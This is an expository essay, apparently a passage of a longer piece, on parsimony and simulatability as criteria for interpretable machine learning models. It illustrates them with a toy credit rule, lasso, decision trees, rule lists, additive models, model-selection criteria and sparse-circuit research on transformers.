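# Parsimony and simulatability as criteria for interpretable models, and the measurement of the human effort they require

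## Interpretable models and the origin of the two criteria

In machine learning, a model is interpretable if a person can explain its predictions by reading the model itself. A short list of if-then rules is the standard example. Researchers who call a model interpretable often mean that it is either parsimonious or simulatable. A parsimonious model's predictions trace back to a few components, each with a simple explanation of what it does. A model is simulatable if a person who has the input and a description of the model can work out the prediction by hand in reasonable time.

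Both terms are used mostly for supervised models. A supervised model is a function that predicts something about a case from its features, the measured items that describe it. A learning algorithm picks the function by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes. For a bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan, the past cases are old loans, and the features might include the applicant's income or number of missed payments.

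An invented lender records three yes-or-no features of each applicant. L means that the applicant has two or more late payments, D that the debt ratio is above 40%, and Y that the account is under two years old. The lender predicts default if L is true, or if D and Y are both true, and predicts repayment otherwise. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses similar features, such as the number of late payments, the debt ratio and the average age of accounts, and cites interpretability as a reason for its choice of model.

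### How four kinds of model reach a prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the features, the b's are the coefficients, and b₀ is a constant. For a yes-or-no prediction, the modeller sets a cut-off on the score. The lender's rule has this form, with 2 points for L, 1 point each for D and Y, and a prediction of default at 2 points or more. In logistic regression, the method FICO uses, the score is the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, so raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of that feature's coefficient.

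With hundreds of features the sum gets long, and a common way to shorten it is to penalise the size of the coefficients. The learning algorithm then minimises the model's error on the past cases plus λ(|b₁| + … + |bₖ|), where the modeller picks λ. A larger λ drives more coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their features from the sum. The result is a sparse linear model. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, treats it as the canonical interpretable model, because a reader can compute any prediction in a single pass over the remaining features.

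To use a decision tree, the reader starts at the top, answers a question about the case, follows the matching branch to the next question, and stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each question is a split, usually of the form "is this feature above that threshold?". The usual algorithm finds the feature and threshold that best separate the outcomes, splits the data there, and repeats the process within each part until further splits no longer improve predictions on data held back for testing. The lender's rule becomes a tree with three splits. The first is on L, where yes leads to a prediction of default and no leads to the split on D. If the answer there is no, the prediction is repayment. If it is yes, the reader goes to the split on Y, where yes means default and no means repayment.

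A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. According to the textbook chapter *Decision Rules*, the reader goes down the list and takes the prediction of the first rule whose condition holds. If no condition holds, the reader uses the default rule at the bottom. For the lender, the list is "if L, then default; else if D and Y, then default; else repay".

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a rule list of more realistic size, with seven rules that give the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Its makers fitted it to the records of 12,586 patients. Consider a patient of 65 who has had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) but has neither hemiplegia nor a recorded cerebrovascular disorder. The first rule concerns hemiplegia in patients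 over 60 and the second concerns cerebrovascular disorder, so neither applies. The third concerns transient ischaemic attacks, and the reader stops there with a risk of 23.8%. That figure holds only for patients to whom the first two rules do not apply, so quoting the third rule alone misstates the model. Unordered sets of rules avoid this dependence, but two rules can then apply to the same case and disagree, and the modeller has to add a voting scheme to settle it.

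The fourth kind, the generalized additive model, keeps the sum of the linear model but replaces each straight-line term with a curve:

g(expected outcome) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here g is a fixed transformation, such as the log-odds, and each f is a curve that the algorithm fits to one feature. The reader looks up the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights. If the lender used the raw number of late payments, the first curve would be a step, with 0 points for zero or one late payment and 2 points for two or more. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, and a reader can view these terms as heatmaps.

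Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted a model of this last type to 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, to predict who would die. As Murdoch and colleagues recount, the researchers inspected the separate terms and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals knew this and treated asthmatic patients aggressively, so those patients died less often, and the model reproduced that pattern from the records. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed care. Because the asthma term was a separate part of the sum, the researchers could see it and remove it.

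### One rule in three forms

We now have the lender's rule as a points score and as a tree. The rule depends on three yes-or-no features, so there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of applicant, and a table can list them all with their predictions. The table below also gives each applicant's points and path through the tree, so the reader can check that the forms agree.

| L | D | Y | Points | Path through the tree | Prediction |
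|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | L no, D no | repay |
| no | no | yes | 1 | L no, D no | repay |
| no | yes | no | 1 | L no, D yes, Y no | repay |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | L no, D yes, Y yes | default |
| yes | no | no | 2 | L yes | default |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | L yes | default |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | L yes | default |
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | L yes | default |

The score and the tree agree, since every applicant with 2 or more points ends at a default leaf and the three applicants with fewer points end at a repayment leaf. Two or more late payments (L) earn 2 points, which is enough to reach the cut-off, while D and Y reach it only together. The score, the tree and the table are therefore three representations of one function, meaning three forms in which a reader can see the model. No test of their predictions could distinguish them, but a person might well find one quicker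 to use than another.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

In each of these cases the reader works from the model itself. Sankaran calls such models glass boxes and contrasts them with techniques for explaining a black box, a model whose inner workings are too complex to read. These techniques produce post-hoc explanations, in which someone trains the model first and then applies a separate method to describe its behaviour.

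Sankaran's example of a post-hoc method is the partial dependence profile, which describes how a model's output varies with one feature. The analyst picks a feature and a value v, sets the feature to v for every case in the data, leaves everything else about the cases as it was, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, the other features of case i)

The sum runs over the N cases. The method only requires running the model f, so it works on any model, from a points score to a neural network.

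The lender's rule shows how such a summary can hide differences between applicants. For eight applicants, one for each row of the table, the rule predicts default for four when D is set to no for all of them, and for six when D is set to yes. The profile for the debt ratio therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This is correct as an average, but someone who saw only the profile could easily conclude that a high debt ratio adds 0.25 to every applicant's risk. In the actual rule, D changes the prediction only for people with a young account and fewer than two late payments.

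Murdoch and colleagues define the *descriptive accuracy* of an interpretation as the degree to which it captures the relationships that the model has learned. They distinguish it from *predictive accuracy*, which is how well the model fits the world. On their account, simple models give high descriptive accuracy but sometimes predict less well on complex data, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the model's predictions unchanged but may describe them imperfectly. Lipton warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience can end up, deliberately or not, with accounts that are plausible but misleading.

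Readers of a glass-box model have the model itself, so there is no gap between it and a separate explanation. They may still be unable to use it, and parsimony and simulatability are attempts to specify when they can.

### Where the criteria come from

Lipton introduced the term "simulatability" to the discussion in a paper he wrote for a 2016 workshop. He complained that authors kept calling their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He sorted the meanings he found into post-hoc explanation and transparency. Transparency could apply to the whole model (simulatability), its individual parts (decomposability) or the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time, though Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective.

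Parsimony is the older criterion, and Sankaran presents it as a principle that interpretability research shares with classical statistics. Murdoch and colleagues list a similar criterion, sparsity, which they define as a limit on the number of non-zero parameters, and treat it as separate from simulatability. Sankaran's parsimony starts from a similar count but also requires each component to come with a simple story. This requirement overlaps with Lipton's decomposability, under which every input, parameter and calculation should make intuitive sense. It also lets Sankaran apply parsimony beyond linear models. A generalized additive model can be parsimonious because it allows few interactions between features, and a latent variable model can be parsimonious because it explains the data through few hidden quantities.

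Sankaran paired parsimony and simulatability as the criteria people invoke when they call a linear model interpretable. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) instead used Lipton's three kinds of transparency to sort the nine regression methods and seven classification methods they tested on 216 datasets. They placed decision trees under simulatability, and linear models, including sparse ones, under decomposability. They chose not to measure interpretability itself because, they said, no generally accepted metric for it exists. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has also lacked a general theory from which to design interpretable methods, and they propose one.

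Sankaran cautions that even among glass boxes, the definitions remain somewhat ambiguous, and that "simulatability alone does not quantify the user effort required to form predictions". A linear model with many non-zero coefficients is unwieldy and a deep tree takes time to parse, but a patient person could in principle work through either. Sankaran describes simulatability as how *easy* it would be for a user to derive the prediction manually, which makes it a matter of degree, but he gives no unit for it. It could be measured in time, attention or mistakes.

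He also cautions that simulatability does not measure whether the predictions are accurate. The three forms of the lender's rule give the same predictions for all eight applicants, but that agreement is no evidence that people with two late payments go on to default. The lender might have set the 40% threshold in the wrong place, or picked features that have little to do with repayment, and a loan officer could still reproduce every prediction.

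The rule is about as good as a model can get by either criterion, since it has three features and fits in one sentence. But a loan officer has to apply it and an applicant may want to contest the result, so both have reason to ask what parsimony and simulatability guarantee to a person who must read the model.

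## Parsimony: few components, each with a simple story

Sankaran defines a model as parsimonious if it has few components and each one has a simple story. A component here is any part of the model that a reader has to take in, such as a coefficient, a split or a rule. A model can meet either condition without the other.

Suppose the lender swaps its rule for a logistic regression on 500 yes-or-no features. Every coefficient has the same simple story, that the feature, if present, multiplies the odds of default by a certain number, but there are too many coefficients for a person to take in. Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, use almost the same example, a logistic regression on more than 500 attributes, to show that a model of an interpretable type can still be hard to interpret. A full table of cases is the extreme example. Each row is a plain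 sentence, but 20 yes-or-no features produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows.

A model can have only one component and still lack a simple story. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, cite a nonlinear model with one adjustable parameter that can produce patterns ranging from a straight trend to the outline of an elephant. Nobody can say in a sentence what that parameter does. Latent variable models can fail in the same way. Sankaran grants that a reader can interpret their hidden quantities only by relating them to existing knowledge, so a model with three factors that match nothing familiar has few components but no simple story.

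Researchers who measure parsimony tend to count components without assessing whether each has a simple story. Stevens and De Smedt define parsimony as the number of attributes with non-zero weights (although their printed formula counts only positive weights, and so would miss any attribute with a negative coefficient). *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations of black-box models. It defines parsimony as conciseness, and the most common parsimony metric it found, in 51 publications, is the size of the explanation. It classifies agreement with human expectations separately, as plausibility. It also reports that few metrics of any kind come with a threshold for what counts as good.

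If parsimony is measured only by counting components, a short but false explanation can score better than a longer, accurate one. Stevens and De Smedt count the weights in the explanation rather than in the model, so a neural network with a brief post-hoc explanation can score better than a logistic regression that a person can read directly. They therefore add faithfulness as a separate requirement. Their example is a rain forecast with the explanation "if the grass is green, it will rain", which is easy to follow but wrong about how the forecast was made.

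### How training keeps the count low

Which components modellers usually count depends on the kind of model. They count the non-zero coefficients in a linear model, the splits or leaves in a tree, and the rules, or conditions within rules, in a rule list. They count the interactions in a generalized additive model and the factors in a latent variable model.

The direct way to get a small linear model would be to find the best one with, say, at most five features. With 40 features to choose from there are 658,008 different sets of five, and the number climbs quickly as features are added. The penalty on coefficient size from the previous section avoids this search. Statisticians call the method the lasso. For an outcome y that is a number, it picks the coefficients that minimise

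(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₖxᵢₖ)² + λ(|b₁| + … + |bₖ|)

The sum runs over the n past cases. The first part is half the average squared error, and the second part is the penalty. The constant b₀ is not penalized because it doesn't belong to any feature.

A case with one feature shows why some coefficients become exactly zero. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome has mean 0, and their covariance is c. The objective for the coefficient b is then ½b² − cb + λ|b|, plus a constant. When c and b are both positive, the slope of the objective is b − c + λ, which reaches zero at b = c − λ. If c is smaller than λ, the slope is positive for every b above zero, so the best choice is b = 0. With λ = 0.15, a feature with c = 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.35, one with c = 0.2 gets 0.05, and one with c = 0.1 gets 0. The same calculation applies to each feature when there are several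 uncorrelated ones. A penalty on the squared coefficient, (λ/2)b², would instead give b = c/(1 + λ), which shrinks every coefficient but removes none.

The lasso also shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps. In the example, a feature whose unpenalised coefficient would be 0.5 ends up with 0.35, so a reader who takes the coefficient as the strength of the association will underestimate it. Correlated features cause more trouble. If two features are exact copies of each other, the error depends only on the sum of their coefficients, and so does the penalty as long as both have the same sign. The algorithm can put the whole weight on one copy or divide it between both without changing the objective, so the data don't determine whether the model has one component or two. With near copies, a small change in the data can change which feature the lasso keeps, and therefore the story the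 reader gets.

For trees, modellers commonly grow a large tree and then prune it, removing splits to minimise error + α × (number of leaves), where α corresponds to λ. In latent variable models, the modeller often fixes the number of factors in advance.

### Parsimony for a statistician and for a reader

Statisticians have their own reason to penalise complexity, which is that a flexible model can fit the noise in its data. Two standard criteria for choosing between models are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

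AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of cases, and L is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. An extra parameter lowers AIC if it raises ln L by more than 1. To lower BIC, it must raise ln L by more than half of ln n, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 cases, so BIC tends to select smaller models.

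A third approach, minimum description length, selects the model that gives the shortest total message for transmitting the data. The message has two parts. The first describes the model, and the second gives the data in a code based on the model's predictions, so that well-predicted outcomes take few bits. A complicated model lengthens the first part, so it has to shorten the second by at least as much.

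None of these criteria involves a reader. The main goal of AIC and BIC is arguably predictive accuracy, with parsimony as a by-product, as Dubova and colleagues point out. They distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model has *parsimony by constraints* if it is inflexible, meaning that it could fit only a few distinct patterns of data. For an untested drug, the hypothesis that it does nothing is tightly constrained, while the hypothesis that it has some effect, good or bad, of any size, is compatible with nearly every result. Dubova and colleagues count description length and the number of parameters among the ways to enforce this kind of parsimony. A model has *parsimony by components* if it has few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or processes, and this is mostly what parsimony means for a reader.

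Models with more components can often fit more patterns, as when a feature is added to a regression. But a model can have many components and little flexibility if the components leave nothing to adjust. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, which has many theoretical parts and makes extremely precise predictions. The elephant curve has only one component, yet almost nothing constrains what it can fit. The AIC penalty would count that component as a single parameter, the same as the slope of a straight line.

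Dubova and colleagues also ask whether parsimony belongs to a class of models or to one fitted model. A reader has only the fitted model. The lender's 40% threshold on the debt ratio would count toward k, the number of adjusted parameters, if an algorithm had searched the data for it, but not if a regulator had imposed it. The loan officer reads the same rule in both cases. Description length is a little closer to a reader's interests, since a weight of 2 takes fewer bits to write than a weight of 1.973. But a short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is.

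### The count depends on the representation

Measuring parsimony by counting components requires deciding what a component is. Dubova and colleagues admit that this is often unclear, and that a modeller might have to choose between counting nodes, root causes or variables. Even the lender's small rule has three splits when written as a tree, three weights and a cut-off as a points score, and eight rows as a table.

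The differences are small with three features but grow as features are added. A second lender might record nine warning signs and predict default if at least five are present. As a points score, this rule needs nine weights of 1 and a cut-off of 5. A tree for the same rule needs at least 252 leaves, and therefore at least 251 splits. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine signs, and the tree must find all five before it can predict default, so applicants with different sets of five end at different leaves. There are also 126 ways to have exactly four signs, and the tree must find all five absences before it can predict no default, so these applicants need another 126 leaves.

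Other rules favour the tree. Suppose a third lender looks at the debt ratio (D) for accounts under two years old (Y) and at late payments (L) for older accounts. A tree needs three splits, one on Y and one in each branch, but no points score can represent this rule. An applicant with Y and D defaults, and so does one with only L, so their combined points must be at least twice the cut-off. An applicant with Y and L repays, and so does one with only D, so their combined points must be less than twice the cut-off. But each pair has one Y, one D and one L between them, so the two totals are equal. A sum could represent the rule only if the modeller added a term for a combination of features.

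| Rule | Points score | Tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original lender's rule | 3 weights, 1 cut-off | 3 splits | 8 rows |
| At least five of nine warning signs | 9 weights, 1 cut-off | at least 251 splits | 512 rows |
| D for young accounts, L for older ones | impossible | 3 splits | 8 rows |

Anyone who calls a model parsimonious therefore has to say in which form. Comparing a ten-weight score with a ten-split tree requires a rule for how many splits one weight is worth, and the counts alone don't provide that rule.

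The choice of features also changes the count. Stevens and De Smedt work with records of business processes, such as the handling of a loan application, in which many attributes change from one step to the next. They describe replacing each changing numeric attribute with its minimum, maximum, mean, sum and standard deviation, so one quantity can contribute five components. A modeller can also lower the count. The lender could calculate a "stability index" from 40 inputs and predict default whenever the index falls below 0.3. This model has one split, even if the index is the output of a neural network. Any model can be turned into a one-component model this way, so a low count means little until the reader knows which inputs are available without further calculation.

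Some readers can reasonably treat a large structure as one component. Dubova and colleagues describe a model of working memory that contains thousands of simulated neurons. The model is hard to interpret neuron by neuron, but it offers insight to a scientist who thinks in terms of brain areas and knows what each area does. The right number of components in that case depends on the reader's training, so it cannot be calculated from the model alone.

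### The story depends on the other components

Lipton pointed out that the coefficient linking flu vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes features such as old age. Some invented figures show how this happens.

| | Flu among vaccinated people | Flu among unvaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| 65 or under | 6 of 200 (3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
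| Everyone | 166 of 1,000 (16.6%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination alone gives vaccination a coefficient of +6.6 percentage points. Adding a feature for being over 65 changes the ordinary least-squares coefficient to −6 points, the average of the differences within the two age groups. People over 65 are more likely both to get flu and to have been vaccinated, so the vaccination coefficient in the one-feature model includes the effect of age.

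Each coefficient correctly describes its own model, but the story a reader can attach to it depends on the model's other features. "Vaccination lowers the predicted risk" is shorthand for "vaccination lowers the predicted risk among people who match on every other feature in this model". That condition is easy to keep in mind with one other feature but hard with 30. Removing components for parsimony can therefore change the stories of those that remain. Dubova and colleagues report a real example, in which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues related the price of LEGO sets to the minimum age printed on the box. The estimated relationship was positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model included features such as the number and weight of the pieces. Dubova and colleagues conclude that a modeller often has to make a model more complex before it can explain anything about the world.

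Each rule in a rule list depends on the rules before it. The third rule of the stroke list, for example, applies only when the first two do not, so it would need both exceptions written into it to be true by itself. The seventh rule would need six exceptions, and the whole list would need 0 + 1 + … + 6 = 21. The rules look simple because their order implies these exceptions. Splits in a tree similarly depend on the splits above them. In the lender's tree, the split on Y matters only for applicants with fewer than two late payments and a high debt ratio.

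People can misunderstand even a story with no conditions attached. Dubova and colleagues cite an experiment in which Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth asked academic economists, who use regressions for a living, to interpret a linear regression with a single variable. Such a model is about as parsimonious as a model gets, yet the economists drew faulty inferences from it and did not notice their mistakes.

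### Räz on why linear models and trees are readable

In *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024), the philosopher Tim Räz starts from the models that most researchers already accept as readable and examines what a person grasps when they understand a trained model's predictions over its whole range of inputs. On his account, a person grasps the model to some degree, for instance by seeing how changing an input alters the output, or by foreseeing the model's general behaviour without calculating.

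Räz lists several properties that make linear models easier to understand. Each coefficient gives the strength of one input, the contributions add up, and in one or two dimensions a reader can picture the whole function as a line or a flat surface. The same change in an input also has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model responds at one point knows how it responds at all of them. With a tree, a reader can't infer the behaviour in one region of the input space from the behaviour in another. They start with the whole division of the input space, which the splits describe simply, and then look up the prediction for each region.

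Räz looked for a mathematical property that makes both linear models and small trees readable and found none. Small trees are not in general linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which a tree represents with no splits and a linear model with every coefficient at zero. He concludes that linear models and trees belong to two different paradigms of interpretability.

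The lack of a common measure for weights and splits also matters in multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a hybrid method that Räz discusses. MARS builds a model out of bent lines, each flat on one side of a threshold, and multiplies some of them together to capture interactions. To decide how many terms to keep, it uses a penalty that increases with both the number of variables and the number of splits. Räz observes that simplicity in MARS is a sum of two different kinds of simplicity, and that there is no theory of how to weigh one against the other. The modeller picks a ratio, perhaps the one that gives the best predictions.

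The preprint of the same paper, *ML Interpretability* (Räz, 2022), describes a model as less interpretable when it has more inputs, more parts, less regular curves in single variables, or more complex interactions. Räz doubts that these combine into one consistent score. For example, a small tree can involve interactions among many features and remain easy to read, because each step is a yes-or-no decision. A limit of two features per interaction, chosen because a reader can still plot those, would rule out such a tree.

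This account handles some of the objections to parsimony well. Räz does not discuss rule lists, but a rule list is a lopsided tree, and on his account the reader of a tree should take in the whole division before looking at any one part. A late rule that is false by itself is then a problem only for someone who quotes it without the rules before it. Räz also accepts that readability depends on the representation, because he thinks people grasp both kinds of model through the form in which they see them.

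Räz's answer to the flu case is weaker. He agrees with Lipton that coefficients depend on the choice of features, but he classes this as a problem of understanding the world *with* a model and restricts his account to understanding *of* a model. The restriction is coherent, since a reader who knows that the vaccination coefficient is +6.6 points does understand the one-feature model. But it leaves the simple story with very little content, because any coefficient then has one, namely that the output changes by this much per unit of the feature. The doctors in the pneumonia study wanted more than that. They could tell something was wrong with the asthma term because they compared its effect in the model with what they knew about asthma.

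Räz treats engineered features the same way, but the restriction does not seem to fit them. If the stability index is the result of a long calculation from 40 inputs, the reader cannot say how the prediction would change if the applicant's income changed, and so does not fully understand the model itself. Räz could reply that the index is the input and the 40 quantities lie outside the model, but then someone else's decision about where the model begins determines how readable it is.

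### Which count matters in a neural network

Large neural networks are the hardest case for parsimony. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that training adjusts billions of connections, or weights, and produces a dense web that no human can easily decipher. Researchers have tried to get back to a small number of components in two places, the network's activations and its weights.

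Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network produces while it processes a piece of text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates one layer's activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The d's are fixed patterns of activation, and the a's measure how strongly each pattern is present in the current input. In the standard design, training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty λ(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|). This is the lasso penalty again, applied to each input separately, and it leaves most of the a's at zero. Researchers then look for a story for each pattern, usually by examining the texts on which it is active.

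Suppose a dictionary has a million patterns, 100 of which are active on a given word. Understanding what the layer represents at that word takes 100 stories, but showing that the layer never represents an applicant's ethnicity requires considering all million patterns. The lender's tree has the same gap on a small scale, since it has four leaves and each applicant reaches one. Dubova and colleagues argue that a model with many parameters, only a few of which respond to any given input, may be easier to interpret than a small model in which every parameter responds to everything. That is plausible for single inputs, but for claims about the whole model, the relevant number is the model size, the total number of components.

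The active count is also easy to lower by enlarging the dictionary. In the extreme, the dictionary is a lookup table with one entry for every possible input, and exactly one entry is active each time. Description length accounts for the dictionary's size. Specifying which 100 entries are active takes about 800 bits with a dictionary of 10,000 entries and about 1,470 bits with a dictionary of a million.

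Neither number covers the calculation that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object that methods based on sparse activations produce readable results by abstracting away calculations that researchers only partly understand, so the results may partly reflect the chosen abstraction. Their alternative, developed at OpenAI, is to make the weights sparse.

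The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit is a set of nodes (neurons and similar small units) and the non-zero weights that connect them, called edges. They removed a node by freezing it at its average activation.

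At any given level of task performance, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a circuit from the network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they also looked by hand for a simple explanation of each component. The circuit that predicts a string's closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a unit that copies information from earlier positions in the text) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value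 determines whether the model predicts a double or single closing mark.

The story for the circuit that closes nested lists correctly predicted a mistake nobody had seen, which is much better evidence for it than sounding reasonable. In this story, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model fail. Long lists did cause this failure in the isolated circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar capability.

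These are small successes, though. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The explanations hold for the tasks, but only some of the nodes they checked kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a full explanation of those components would have to cover the other 32. Sparse weights also make the models less capable for their size and very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

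Gao and colleagues improved capability and interpretability together by making the network larger while holding the number of non-zero weights constant. The larger network is no less parsimonious by the usual measure, which counts non-zero weights. But they note that the number of bits needed to specify which weights are non-zero grows roughly as the number of non-zero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights, so the larger network has a longer description. This probably matters little to a person tracing a circuit, since the larger network has fewer connections per neuron.

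In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a simple story, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description was a small program that returns yes or no at every position in a text.

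To score a description, they switched the weight back on only where the program returned yes, and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. They then switched it on only where the program returned no, which should recover almost nothing. A weight passed if its best description recovered at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second. They disqualified descriptions that applied to more than half of all positions, because a description that always applied would otherwise pass too easily.

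The models were the sparse code model from OpenAI, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed on the text the language model used to write the description, on one fresh sample, and reliably across ten fresh samples.

| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Reliably across ten |
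|---|---|---|---|
| Code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes components easier to describe as well as reducing their number. The two story models have the same architecture, but the sparse one has more than six times the share of reliably describable weights. The Pythia-70m results are a reason for caution about such descriptions in general. One weight in eight had a description that fitted the text it came from, but almost none of those descriptions held up reliably on other text.

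The remaining weights may have stories that this procedure missed, and some have effects too small to measure properly. Among the weights with large effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed the strictest test. A passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does then. Even so, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the code model did not pass reliably, although its designers had already set about 99% of its weights to zero to make the rest readable.

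## Simulatability: working out a prediction by hand

A loan officer wants to know what the lender's model predicts for an applicant. The number of components in the model does not show whether the officer can work out the prediction by hand, because it does not measure the work each component requires.

Lipton asks that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. In his stricter version, the person can contemplate the entire model at once. For example, most people could add up a points score with 40 weights in a few minutes, but few could keep all 40 weights in mind together.

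### How long is "reasonable"?

Lipton does not say how long a "reasonable" time is. He argues only that human cognition is limited enough to keep any disagreement over the word within several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a calculation that takes two working days is three orders of magnitude longer than one that takes a minute.

A single limit would probably not suit everyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that a person making a decision at a hospital bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist or someone checking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. The same model could therefore be simulatable for an auditor but not for a nurse.

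Barbiero and colleagues build the limit into their theory by defining interpretability relative to a "bounded" user, who has limited time or computing power, but they don't put a number on it either. As an example of a model beyond the limit, they give a rule with a thousand conditions, all of which must hold, and say that no human can meaningfully process it. But an auditor could check the conditions one at a time in an afternoon, stopping at the first one that failed. The example is convincing only if processing a rule means considering it as a whole.

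Wherever the limit lies, a big enough model of any type will exceed it. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list. Such a network can be very small. Recall the lender that looks at the debt ratio (D) for young accounts (Y) and at late payments (L) for older ones. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, this network represents its rule:

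h₁ = max(0, D + Y − 1)

h₂ = max(0, L − Y)

predict default if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1

The intermediate values h₁ and h₂ are the network's hidden units. h₁ equals 1 only for a young account with a high debt ratio, and h₂ equals 1 only for an older account with late payments. A loan officer could work out this network's prediction by hand much faster than that of a logistic regression on 500 features.

### Model size and run length

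Lipton also observes that the total number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path from the top to a leaf. He suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the number of steps needed to reach one prediction.

In the original lender's tree, applicants for whom L holds take one question, and the rest take two if D is no and three if D is yes. If L, D and Y are independent and each holds half the time, the average is

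½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75 questions

If only 10% of applicants have late payments, fewer of them stop at the first question, and the average rises to

0.1 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.35 questions

The tree is the same in both cases, so the average run length depends on who applies as well as on the model.

The points score takes three checks, a sum and a comparison for every applicant. An officer might notice that L alone reaches the cut-off and skip the other two checks, but would then be using the score as a tree.

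A bigger model can have a shorter run length. Suppose the lender redraws the tree with D at the top. If D is no, the officer asks about L and stops. If D is yes, the officer asks about Y, then about L only if Y is no. This tree gives the same predictions but has four splits, because L appears in two branches. When D and Y each hold half the time, it takes 2.25 questions on average, however common late payments are. With late payments at 10%, that is slightly fewer than the three-split tree takes.

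The gap between size and run length widens quickly. A tree needs at least 251 splits to represent the rule that predicts default if an applicant has at least five of nine warning signs. But the officer can stop after finding five signs present or five absent, so no applicant takes more than nine questions, and the average is about 7.5 if the signs are independent and each is present half the time. The points score is much smaller but takes nine checks every time.

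In a tree or a rule list, each condition the reader checks lets them ignore part of the model. Linear models and dense neural networks don't allow this, because every non-zero coefficient or weight enters every prediction.

### Decomposability and the training algorithm

A model can be simulatable without having Lipton's other two kinds of transparency, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, and it can have either of those without being simulatable.

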